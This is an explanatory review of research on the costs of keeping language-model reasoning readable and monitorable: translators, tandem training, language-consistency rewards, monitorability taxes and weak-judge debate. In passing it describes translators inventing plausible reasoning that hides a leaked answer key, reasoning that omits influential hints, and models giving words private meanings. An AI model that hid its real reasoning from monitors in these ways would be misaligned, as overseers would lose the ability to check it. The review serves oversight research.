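The system has to write two texts, which takes extra computation even if the accuracy tax is only a tenth of a point. Under Leike's measure, a translation that takes as much computation as the solution is a tax of 100%. Kim and Lee allow up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) for each text but don't report average lengths. A short translation of a long solution would be a proportionally smaller tax, because a model can read text more efficiently than it can write it.

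The second text also adds delay. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer, so the translator cannot start until the solver has finished. Users who don't need to check the answer can use it immediately, but those who must check it before acting have to wait for the translation.

A developer can reduce the average overhead by running a separate translation model only when somebody needs to monitor the reasoning, as Schulz (2025) suggests in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. If 5% of answers need a translation and each translation takes as much compute as the original solution, the average overhead falls from 100% to 5%. The solver could then keep its working short, since the longer, readable version would be needed only in high-risk cases.

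Training also takes more computation. Kim and Lee drew 16 solver solutions for each of 16,000 problems, or 256,000 in total, before the eight rounds of translator and verifier training. To save computation, they ended a round early once the sneaky translator's average score overtook the faithful one's. The solver and the translator are each a small set of extra weights added to the same Llama 2 model, so a developer could run both with one copy of that model in memory. A developer can also add a translator to a finished solver without retraining the solver, so the model that produces the answers is never trained to deceive anyone.

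### Justifications and records

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its answer matches the solver's. Researchers who study explanations usually use the word more strictly, to mean that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A translation can meet the first standard but not the second, because it can give the reader good grounds to accept the answer without describing the reasoning that produced it.

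For some purposes a justification is enough. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes "verifiability without transparency", in which a person accepts a claim because it passes enough checks, without knowing how the model produced it. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can pick one of the schedule's J requirements at random and check the entries against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the organiser will find it with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's arguments.

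Other checks are more powerful. A standard randomised test for matrix multiplication passes a wrong product at most half the time, so the chance that a wrong product passes five independent tests is at most 1 in 32. But people make mistakes when checking, so each extra check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a person carries out each of five checks correctly 98% of the time, and the model always responds adequately, Zhang and colleagues' bound guarantees only that a true claim will be accepted at least about 90% of the time. They tested the procedure with a second language model as the verifier, so they did not measure how reliable people would be.

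A justification is not enough when the overseer needs to know what the model did. If a solver finds an answer in a leaked answer key, a translator could still write a valid derivation. The reader would be right to accept the answer but would learn nothing about the leak. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning but reward it based only on the answers and the verifier's score. It can therefore get a higher reward by replacing the solver's messy reasoning with a tidy invention. Schulz wants translations for monitoring, which requires a record of what the model did, but leaves open how to tell an accurate translation from a merely plausible one. This problem already affects commercial products. Roytburg and colleagues left models such as GPT-5 out of their comparison because the developers' interfaces return only summaries written after the reasoning.

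Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the two properties separately. To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, make the model answer, and record how much the probability of its final answer changes. If the probability barely changes, the answer was effectively fixed before the model started writing. To test whether a reader can use the reasoning, they remove the stated answer and ask another model to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer.

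Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. When they added both measures to the reward, both improved and accuracy was as high as with ordinary training. These results are encouraging, but the reader test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. The first measure cannot rule out that the model relied on something it didn't write down.

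Knowing more about a model's internal reasoning doesn't necessarily make its behaviour easier to monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied three reasoning models. On questions about security vulnerabilities, they found internal signals that influenced the models' behaviour, but a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always predicting the more common outcome. On factual questions that included a hint from an authority, a monitor could detect which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals did not isolate a compact mechanism that caused the change.

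### Training with a weaker partner

A developer can also try to make the original reasoning readable, so that a second text isn't needed. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) do this by having a stronger "senior" model write each solution together with a weaker "junior" one. They adapted the idea from earlier work on chess, in which a strong program learned to win alongside a weaker partner.

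A senior and a junior model both read the problem and the solution so far, and each proposes the next piece of text. At the start of each word, a coin toss decides which model's text is used. If the joint solution reaches the right answer, training makes the senior more likely to write that way again, while the junior stays fixed. The senior will tend to fail if it writes something the junior can't continue, so training favors writing the junior can follow. After training, the senior works alone.

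In the main experiment, the senior was a Llama 2 model that other developers had tuned on grade-school mathematics. It had learned from its training data to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior, an ordinary Llama 2 chat model, didn't use this notation. The share of the senior's answers containing the notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training updates.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers with the notation |
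|---|---|---|
| Senior before training | 39% | 99% |
| Senior after 20 updates | 33% | 0% |
| Senior later in training | About 30% | 0% |
| Senior trained the same way without the junior | 34%, down from 40% | 99% |
| Junior | 24% | None |

West and colleagues emphasise that the senior stayed ahead of the junior, though its lead shrank from 15 points to about 6. A developer who already has the senior would instead compare the senior's accuracy with where it started. It had lost 6 points by the time the notation disappeared and about 9 by the end.

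The junior accounted for only part of this loss. When the senior trained alone by the same method, it also lost 6 points, and it kept the notation. That leaves about 3 points due to the partnership. West and colleagues suspect the training method, which discarded failed solutions. Solutions to easy problems succeed more often, so the model gradually adapted to those problems.

They then changed the method to learn from failures as well and to give less weight to the junior's words. The notation still disappeared and accuracy stayed at about 40%, so the senior no longer lost accuracy relative to the starting model. Training with a junior may still have limited the senior's accuracy, though. The run without a junior used the simpler method, and the improved method might have raised accuracy further if the senior had trained alone.

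The disappearance of the notation shows that the senior adapted to the junior, but not that people found its solutions easier to check. In further experiments, the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the English-speaking senior switched to the junior's language within 80 updates. With a French-speaking junior, the senior's accuracy ended up at 22–24% under the original method, though the improved method kept it above 30%. The change of language would have left an English-speaking overseer worse off, so the choice of junior matters.

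### Tandem training on harder problems

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, both with and without a junior, which was a frozen copy of the model from before training. The training algorithm and the reward for correct answers were otherwise the same.

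Working alone, the tandem-trained model solved 54.9% of the test problems within four attempts, and the ordinarily trained one solved 55.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Jiao and colleagues then had each model alternate with the junior, one reasoning step at a time. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, and the ordinarily trained one kept 94.3%.

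A simpler way to keep a model close to the junior is to penalise it for choosing different words from the junior's. This penalty didn't help with handoffs at its usual strength. It did at a hundred times that strength, but the model's solo score fell to 50.2%, more than 5 points below ordinary training. Another option is to stop ordinary training early. At the step where Jiao and colleagues stopped the tandem run, the junior could predict the ordinary model's text slightly more easily than the tandem-trained model's. But the ordinary model scored 53.1% alone and kept only 95.2% of that score when it shared the work.

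Most of the extra computing time for tandem training comes before release, because the trained model needs neither a partner nor a translation. During training, both models have to run for every piece of text, which roughly halves the speed of generation. Jiao and colleagues chose a tandem model from step 120 and an ordinary one from step 200, so total training time rose only about 20%, from 7.8 to 9.4 hours. With equal numbers of steps, it would have roughly doubled.

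If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never finishing one. To prevent this, Jiao and colleagues let control change between words. They also toss the coin again during long formulas, which may contain no ordinary word breaks.

They also warn that successful handoffs don't prove understanding, because the junior might correct the senior's mistakes or solve part of the problem independently. Tandem training also has no sneaky role, so it doesn't prepare a reader for deliberate errors. Roytburg and colleagues found a link between reasoning a weak model can continue and reasoning it can check, which is some indirect evidence for the method. In mathematics, when a model's reasoning was more useful to weaker models, a larger share of a weak monitor's error warnings were right (a correlation of 0.90). On graduate-level science questions, the relationship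 disappeared once they accounted for the length of the reasoning.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that uses several readers. A model's reasoning is cut off partway, and three models of similar size finish it. The original model earns a reward when they reach its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Training with this reward alone reduced average accuracy by 3.2 points for one 14-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for another. Adding a reward for correctness to the same training run didn't solve the problem. A separate training step, applied only to the final answers, raised both models above their starting accuracy, but they still scored about 1 and 1.5 points below models trained only for correctness.

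Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested whether training made the models' reasoning a better record of what influenced their answers. They added a hint to each question and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Before training, the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-14B, mentioned the hint in about 66% of those cases, averaged over four benchmarks. After training, it did so in about 68%, so it still omitted the hint nearly a third of the time.

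## Keeping the reasoning of trained models readable

Most developers train reasoning models without a translator or a weaker partner. They reward correct final answers and don't constrain the text before them, which can leave the chain of thought hard to read. The remedy with the smallest drawbacks so far is a reward for staying in one language. It slightly lowered a small model's coding scores and left its mathematics scores about the same. Forbidding a second language lowered another model's score by 5.6 points on one test and raised it on another. Other remedies barely affect accuracy but make the model write more, which increases computation and waiting time.

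### Why rewarding answers changes the reasoning

In the training run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the first version of the model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program gave each solution a reward r for its final answer and formatting. Training then made the solution more or less likely according to its advantage, A:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

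Training gave every word of a correct solution the same credit, whether or not a person could follow it. So if the correct solutions in a group contained more Chinese than the wrong ones, the model would learn to write more Chinese.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined a small model at several points during reinforcement learning. Within each group, solutions that switched between English and Chinese did better than solutions in one language, and switching became more common as training went on.

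Earlier stages of training tend to reduce language mixing, because people usually write example answers in one language and prefer to read them that way. Li and colleagues gave related models Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages on 14.8% of the problems when it had only been pretrained, and on 8.8% after training on human examples and preferences. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same series that had gone through reinforcement learning, mixed them on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English versions. These models differ in more than one stage of training, so Li and colleagues call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary.

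Some of the language switches have an obvious use. Midway through a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, QwQ wrote the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two and is more ambiguous. QwQ also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve those problems.

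### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek's remedy was a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words.

A chain of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets a language-consistency score of 0.95, which DeepSeek added directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, those 50 words lower the total reward by 0.05. Including them still raises the expected total reward if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points, so the score discourages mixing languages without ruling it out.

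The advantage formula makes the pressure to use one language vary between questions. When all 16 solutions are correct and properly formatted, they differ only in their language reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences to full strength. The same happens when all 16 are wrong. The pressure is therefore strongest on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and weakest on those where its results are mixed.

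DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without the language consistency reward. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The mathematics score was comparable with the reward, but the coding score was slightly lower. DeepSeek still used the reward for R1, reasoning that people prefer readable output.

Counting words takes almost no computation, so a slight drop in coding performance is almost the only drawback of this measure. However, the evidence comes from one model about a hundredth the size of R1. The reward also does not measure whether the words make sense, so a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

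A model rewarded for keeping to one language can still switch between languages. Li and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero, which had trained without the reward. This conflicts with DeepSeek's account, and Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they generated answers by always taking the most probable next token. They also found that only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in a language other than the question's, against 0.82% for R1-Zero, so R1 switched more often but more briefly. This result fits the design of the reward better, because the reward depends on the share of words in each language rather than the number of switches.

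Besides adding the reward, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained R1 on them before reinforcement learning. Preparing the training data and training R1 took about 46,000 GPU hours, or $92,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, while R1-Zero took 101,000 hours and $202,000. The $92,000 also paid for better writing, helpfulness and safety, so only part of it went to readability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%. The changes together did not lower the score, but there were too many of them to tell whether readability alone did.

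### Forbidding the second language

Li and colleagues tried a stricter measure on QwQ-32B-Preview. Without retraining the model, they blocked it from generating tokens in one language. When they gave it the Chinese MATH500 problems and allowed only Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop.

The result reversed on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which probably contained many such questions in Chinese. The model still tended to switch into English on these questions.

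The 5.6-point drop probably overstates what a developer would lose by training a model to use one language. QwQ had learned to reason in two languages, and the ban removed one without retraining the model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model could adjust during training and lost little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ban itself may lower performance, and they tested it on only one model and only in mathematics.

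To find a better policy than banning switches or leaving them alone, they then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help or hurt. They blocked switches it predicted would hurt and forced those it predicted would help. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, with considerable variation between test splits. On the Gaokao questions, about two thirds of the interventions promoted English, although the model was stronger in Chinese overall.

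A reader who knows only Chinese would gain nothing from that policy. Mixed-language reasoning may not be a problem for a reader who is bilingual or has a translation program, and the developer could then keep the accuracy. Translation does not help, however, if the text has no meaning in any language.

### The dispute over gibberish

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports a more serious problem than switching languages. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Across 14 models, larger ones tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

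If the gibberish helps the models answer, removing it will lower their accuracy. Jose tested this by cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and having the models answer from the part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%.

That figure is a poor estimate of how much performance a model would lose by keeping its reasoning readable. Cutting reasoning short removes everything that would have followed, including any readable steps, and a model would probably do worse even after losing the second half of a clear solution. The experiment compares unreadable text with no text, but to measure the loss, it would have to compare unreadable text with readable reasoning of the same length.

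The gibberish may also have had little to do with training. Jose accessed R1 through a company that hosted its own copy of the model. A 2026 rerun used the same code and the same 100 graduate-level science questions but sent them to a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5, whereas 20% had scored 7 or more (highly illegible) with the original host.

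The second host's copy was also more accurate, with 40.5% of its answers fully correct compared with 36.6%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the original host's copy got 78% wrong and the second host's copy got 48% wrong. If unreadable reasoning had helped the model, the readable copy should have done worse. A faulty installation at the original host would explain both the gibberish and the lower accuracy.

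The paper's author largely accepted this criticism, agreeing that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that the grading model had given bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. But he argued that gibberish might still help a model somewhat, even if readable reasoning would help it more. Text that helps a model but that nobody can monitor is a concern even if the model could have written something more useful. He had also sampled 100 solutions to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, with more legible solutions doing better on some questions and worse on others.

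The reply was that the rerun had addressed a narrower claim, that the gibberish did not help R1 compared with the legible reasoning it could have produced. Whether the gibberish helped compared with stopping early remained untested. The narrower claim is the one that matters for oversight, because if readable reasoning is at least as accurate, a developer can require it without losing accuracy.

The rerun covered only R1, so the question remains open for R1-Zero and QwQ. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can check either copy against the version DeepSeek served.

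Google DeepMind researchers had reached a similar view of R1 using a different method. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the person who asked the question could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer). On difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions, R1 averaged 99.2% of the maximum for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. Qwen3 235B, the least legible of the five models, still averaged 97.3% for legibility. The grader did detect R1 occasionally switching to Chinese.

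These scores leave out part of the problem, because Emmons and colleagues graded only solutions with correct answers. They did this so that a model's confusion on questions it couldn't solve would not count against its legibility. In Jose's original data for R1, however, the same filter would have removed about 70% of the highly illegible solutions, because their answers were wrong.

### What weaker models can use

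A capable model's judgment that reasoning looks clear doesn't show that a weaker reader could use it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by having weaker models try to finish a problem from part of the reasoning. The test covered 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of the law school entrance test. The two weaker models had 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters. A chain of thought scored well if it raised the weaker models' accuracy from the first steps to the last.

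Seven of the 12 models show how the results varied:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues summarise this by saying that the highest-performing models rank lowest for usefulness. That is true of the two GPT-OSS models but not of the next two most accurate models, and the overall negative relationship between accuracy and usefulness was weak.

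Length had a stronger correlation with usefulness (0.68). OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average, more than eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B. Every token takes computation, so if longer reasoning makes a model useful to a weaker reader, the developer has to use more computation for each answer. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the ranking changed only moderately and the negative relationship with accuracy remained, so length isn't the whole explanation.

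The ranking was somewhat relevant to oversight. Roytburg and colleagues asked a small model to judge whether mathematics solutions were correct, and scored it with F1, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of errors it caught. On problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, the small model scored 0.85 when judging DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 0.80 for Kimi's, 0.63 for GPT-OSS-20B's, and only 0.47 for those of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate solver.

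Developers may not have to accept this trade-off. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models, which developers use to score a model's output during training. On problems that every model in the comparison had solved, the scores had almost no relationship with usefulness to weaker readers. Training with such scores does not reward a model for writing for a weaker reader, so the low rankings may reflect this missing incentive rather than an unavoidable trade-off. The tandem training experiments of Jiao and colleagues also suggest this, since their model learned to share its work with a weaker partner with almost no loss of accuracy.

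### When monitoring gets easier during training

Reinforcement learning can also make a model easier to oversee at no extra cost. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it rose in the early steps of two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI warns that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

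Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. In most of their tests, they added a hint to a question and asked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

g-mean² = (share of influenced answers the monitor flags) × (share of other answers it correctly clears).

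A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

Averaged over the two models, the score changed as follows:

| Training problems | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
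| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best point in the first 300 steps, so random variation inflates them somewhat. Even so, most of the benefit came early. The type of problem also mattered, as training one of the models on science made it noticeably harder to monitor on code.

A model's capability was only weakly related to how easy it was to monitor, and the direction of the relationship varied by model and subject. Letting the models write longer solutions during training could improve their performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. A developer that trains only for capability therefore may or may not get a model that is easier to monitor.

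Xiong and colleagues found a way to make the benefit more likely. They trained each model for 600 steps on mathematics, code and science, then for another 600 on following instructions. One model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for training without instruction following, and the other's was 0.57, compared with 0.42. The second stage doubles the number of training steps, but including instruction following from the start achieved almost all of the gain for the first model and more than half for the second. Training on instruction following alone would be a poor substitute, because it did not consistently improve the models' general performance.

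Models can become easier to monitor, for example by mentioning hints more often, without relying more on their written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the question. This helps reconcile their results with those of Yu and colleagues, who found that training for correct answers often made the reasoning less important to the final answer.

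These results are also compatible with the low rankings of the GPT-OSS models. Xiong and colleagues followed individual models through training and asked whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint. Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models from different developers and asked whether a weaker model could continue their work. A chain of thought can mention a hint plainly and still skip steps that a weaker model needs.

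### The monitorability tax

A developer can also make a model easier to monitor by letting it reason for longer, which uses more computation. OpenAI found that this generally helps. It also suspected that larger models are harder to monitor, because they do more computation for each token and can do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

To compare the two effects, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before answering. It measured capability by the average score on three benchmarks, and monitorability with 13 evaluations.

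In general, a smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the capability lost by giving the extra computation to the smaller model instead of the larger one. OpenAI describes that loss as small and the gain in monitorability as far larger.

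Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and a small one uses 1. The large model answers a question at low effort with 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units. The small model needs 15,000 tokens, or 15,000 units, to match its accuracy. By the measure in Leike's post, the tax is 50%. If the developer would have used 15,000 units either way, the large model could have written 1,500 tokens and perhaps solved a few more problems. The tax is then the problems that the small model leaves unsolved, since both models use the same amount of computation.

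The delay can be larger than either figure suggests. In this example the small model writes 15 times as many tokens, so even if it produces each one five times as fast, the user waits three times as long. OpenAI did not include waiting time in its comparison, though it notes that the delay may affect what developers deploy.

The comparison has other gaps. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the rest, possibly by chance. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the reinforcement learning, so the smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks. A developer would also need a suitable smaller model. Developers that have already trained models in several sizes can switch to a smaller one without extra training, but others would have to train one.

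Developers can get some of the benefit without changing models. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The model could still see its earlier reasoning, and wrote more reasoning before it replied. A monitor made better predictions when given this extra text, especially when the model had originally reasoned at low effort. As with a translator, the developer needs to do this only for answers somebody wants to inspect. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

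The monitor needs computation as well. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better, and that monitors able to reason improved when they reasoned for longer. They improved faster with extra reasoning when they could read the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Keeping the reasoning readable can therefore offset some of the resources it requires, because the monitor works better with the same amount of computation.

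### Repairing compressed reasoning

Developers, however, have a commercial reason to make reasoning shorter. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how shorter reasoning affects oversight and how much of the damage they could undo.

The experiment trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer graduate-level science questions correctly in fewer words. The model wrote eight responses to each question. If all eight were correct, any response longer than the median lost up to a full point, with the longest losing the most. If any response was wrong, length didn't affect the score. After 200 steps of this training, the model's reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a test of similar questions, had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24 on average.

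Anwar and colleagues had a language model score the reasoning for legibility and coverage on the 0–4 scales of Emmons and colleagues, and measured monitorability as the geometric mean of the two scores. Average monitorability on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

The repair is a second round of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what follows it. Let x be a question, z the model's reasoning and o its output. The model writes n chains of thought for the same question, z₁ to zₙ, and calculates how probable the output would be after each of them. The reward is

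r = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ P(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens. If the output is equally probable after any of the chains, the reward is zero, because the reasoning reveals nothing that the question didn't. If there are eight chains and the output is plausible only after its own, the expression in brackets reaches its maximum of log 8.

Anwar and colleagues also capped the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so that training would concentrate on the rest. They penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, because it could otherwise raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

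The method requires no correct answers and no monitor, and it reuses solutions the training algorithm already generates. But each output must be scored against every chain of thought for the same question, so eight solutions require 64 calculations. The repaired model examined most closely had trained for 500 steps, two and a half times as long as the compression took.

On GPQA Diamond, the repair recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings in tokens. It did less well on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and on AIME problems:

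| Test | Original score | After 100 steps of compression | After 200 steps | After repair | Loss recovered | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The scores after repair can be calculated from the percentages. Accuracy held steady or improved on MMLU-Pro and AIME, so the main ongoing drawback is the extra text.

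A developer could instead keep both the original and the compressed model and send a quarter of the questions to the original. Without further training, that would recover about 25% of the average loss and give up about 25% of the savings. The repair did far better than this on GPQA Diamond, where it recovered 56.3% of the loss and gave up 19.8% of the savings. It did slightly worse on AIME, where it recovered 23.6% and gave up 27.5%. The comparison is approximate because Anwar and colleagues calculated the savings from median lengths. The repair may have worked best on GPQA Diamond because both the compression and the repair used questions similar to those in that benchmark.

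Stopping the compression early is another option. After 100 steps, the model was more monitorable than the repaired model on AIME and about equal to it on MMLU-Pro, though it would have saved fewer tokens than the fully compressed one. Anwar and colleagues also tried simply rewarding the model for writing more, which was competitive with their method in this experiment but did not reproduce the gains in their other experiments.

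All these scores are close to the maximum of 4, so it is hard to say how much protection was lost or regained. Two other language models also rated the repaired reasoning as better than the compressed reasoning, but the scores don't measure how many more problems a monitor would catch.

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models they had not compressed. With GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, the reasoning grew from 71 sentences to 115, which would add roughly 60% to the cost of generating it. On three safety benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 2% to 11% less, and monitors became better at predicting from part of its reasoning whether its response would be safe. On one of these benchmarks, HarmBench, a monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe responses rose from 64% to 75%, and the share of unsafe responses fell from 26% to 19%.

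## Letting a weaker judge decide a debate

Readable reasoning helps with oversight only if the reader then makes good decisions. If a debate judge chooses the system's answer, the judge's mistakes can make a strong model less accurate than it would be alone. In the best-known experiment, where the judge could not read the text that the debaters were arguing about, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower. When judges can see everything the debaters see, debate has made some of them more accurate and others less. Developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by using debate only in training, but then nobody checks the answers that users receive.

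### The gain and the gap

Let J be the judge's accuracy alone, D the judge's accuracy after a debate, and S the strong model's accuracy when it answers by itself. Then

gain = D − J,

gap = S − D.

The performance tax is S − D, where S is the strong model's accuracy and D is the judge's accuracy with debate. Researchers often report the share of the original accuracy gap that debate closes, (D − J) / (S − J), where J is the judge's accuracy without debate. This share is 0% if debate leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged and 100% if the judge becomes as accurate as the strong model.

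Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured all three accuracies. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, about science-fiction stories with a median length of around 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers. The judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, but it saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. It scored 48% alone, about the same as guessing, and 75.6% after a debate. With the story in front of it, it scored 92.5%. Since the debaters were the same model, 92.5% is also roughly what one of them would have scored by answering directly. So

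gain = 75.6 − 48 = 27.6 points,

gap = 92.5 − 75.6 = 16.9 points,

share recovered = 27.6 / 44.5 = 62%.

Human judges did better, going from 60% accuracy alone to 88% after a debate. That is between 4 and 5 points below GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy when it could read the story. As in the MNIST experiment, this gap holds only if the strong model would have given its honest best answer.

The debates also took far more computation than a direct answer. Each had three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote 16 candidate arguments, for a total of 2 × 3 × 16 = 96. Another 96 short model calls rated the candidates, and the judge saw only the most persuasive one from each debater in each round, six in all. The judge then read each debate twice, with the sides swapped, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. This took 194 calls in total, compared with one for a direct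 answer.

Some of the debate rounds were unnecessary, because model judges were most accurate after only one or two. The extra candidates were more useful, since judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues' 6,476 human judgments also took more than a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each.

Spending more on judges can close much of the gap. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy by 4 points. Pooling the verdicts of about six people raised human accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, but took six times the labour. Another option is to discard verdicts the judge is unsure about. Human judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, but they were that confident on only 65% of the questions, so an overseer would need another way to settle the rest.

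### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

Much of the gain in this experiment came from quotations. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues tried removing either the quotations or the arguments. The judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. The arguments therefore helped the debater with the wrong answer, and the checked quotations limited that advantage. Human judges' mistakes fit this pattern. In about two thirds of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

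In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind, with nine tasks and about 5 million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88% of these questions correctly when it answered directly. Every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate after a debate than without one.

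Every judge was even more accurate when it read the article itself. Giving the judge the source, when possible, takes less work than holding a debate and produces better judgments. Debate is worth holding only when the material is too long or too technical for the judge to use.

In Kenton and colleagues' standard debate, there were three rounds with four candidate arguments per turn, or 24 arguments in all. Cutting the debate to one round made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did writing only one candidate per turn.

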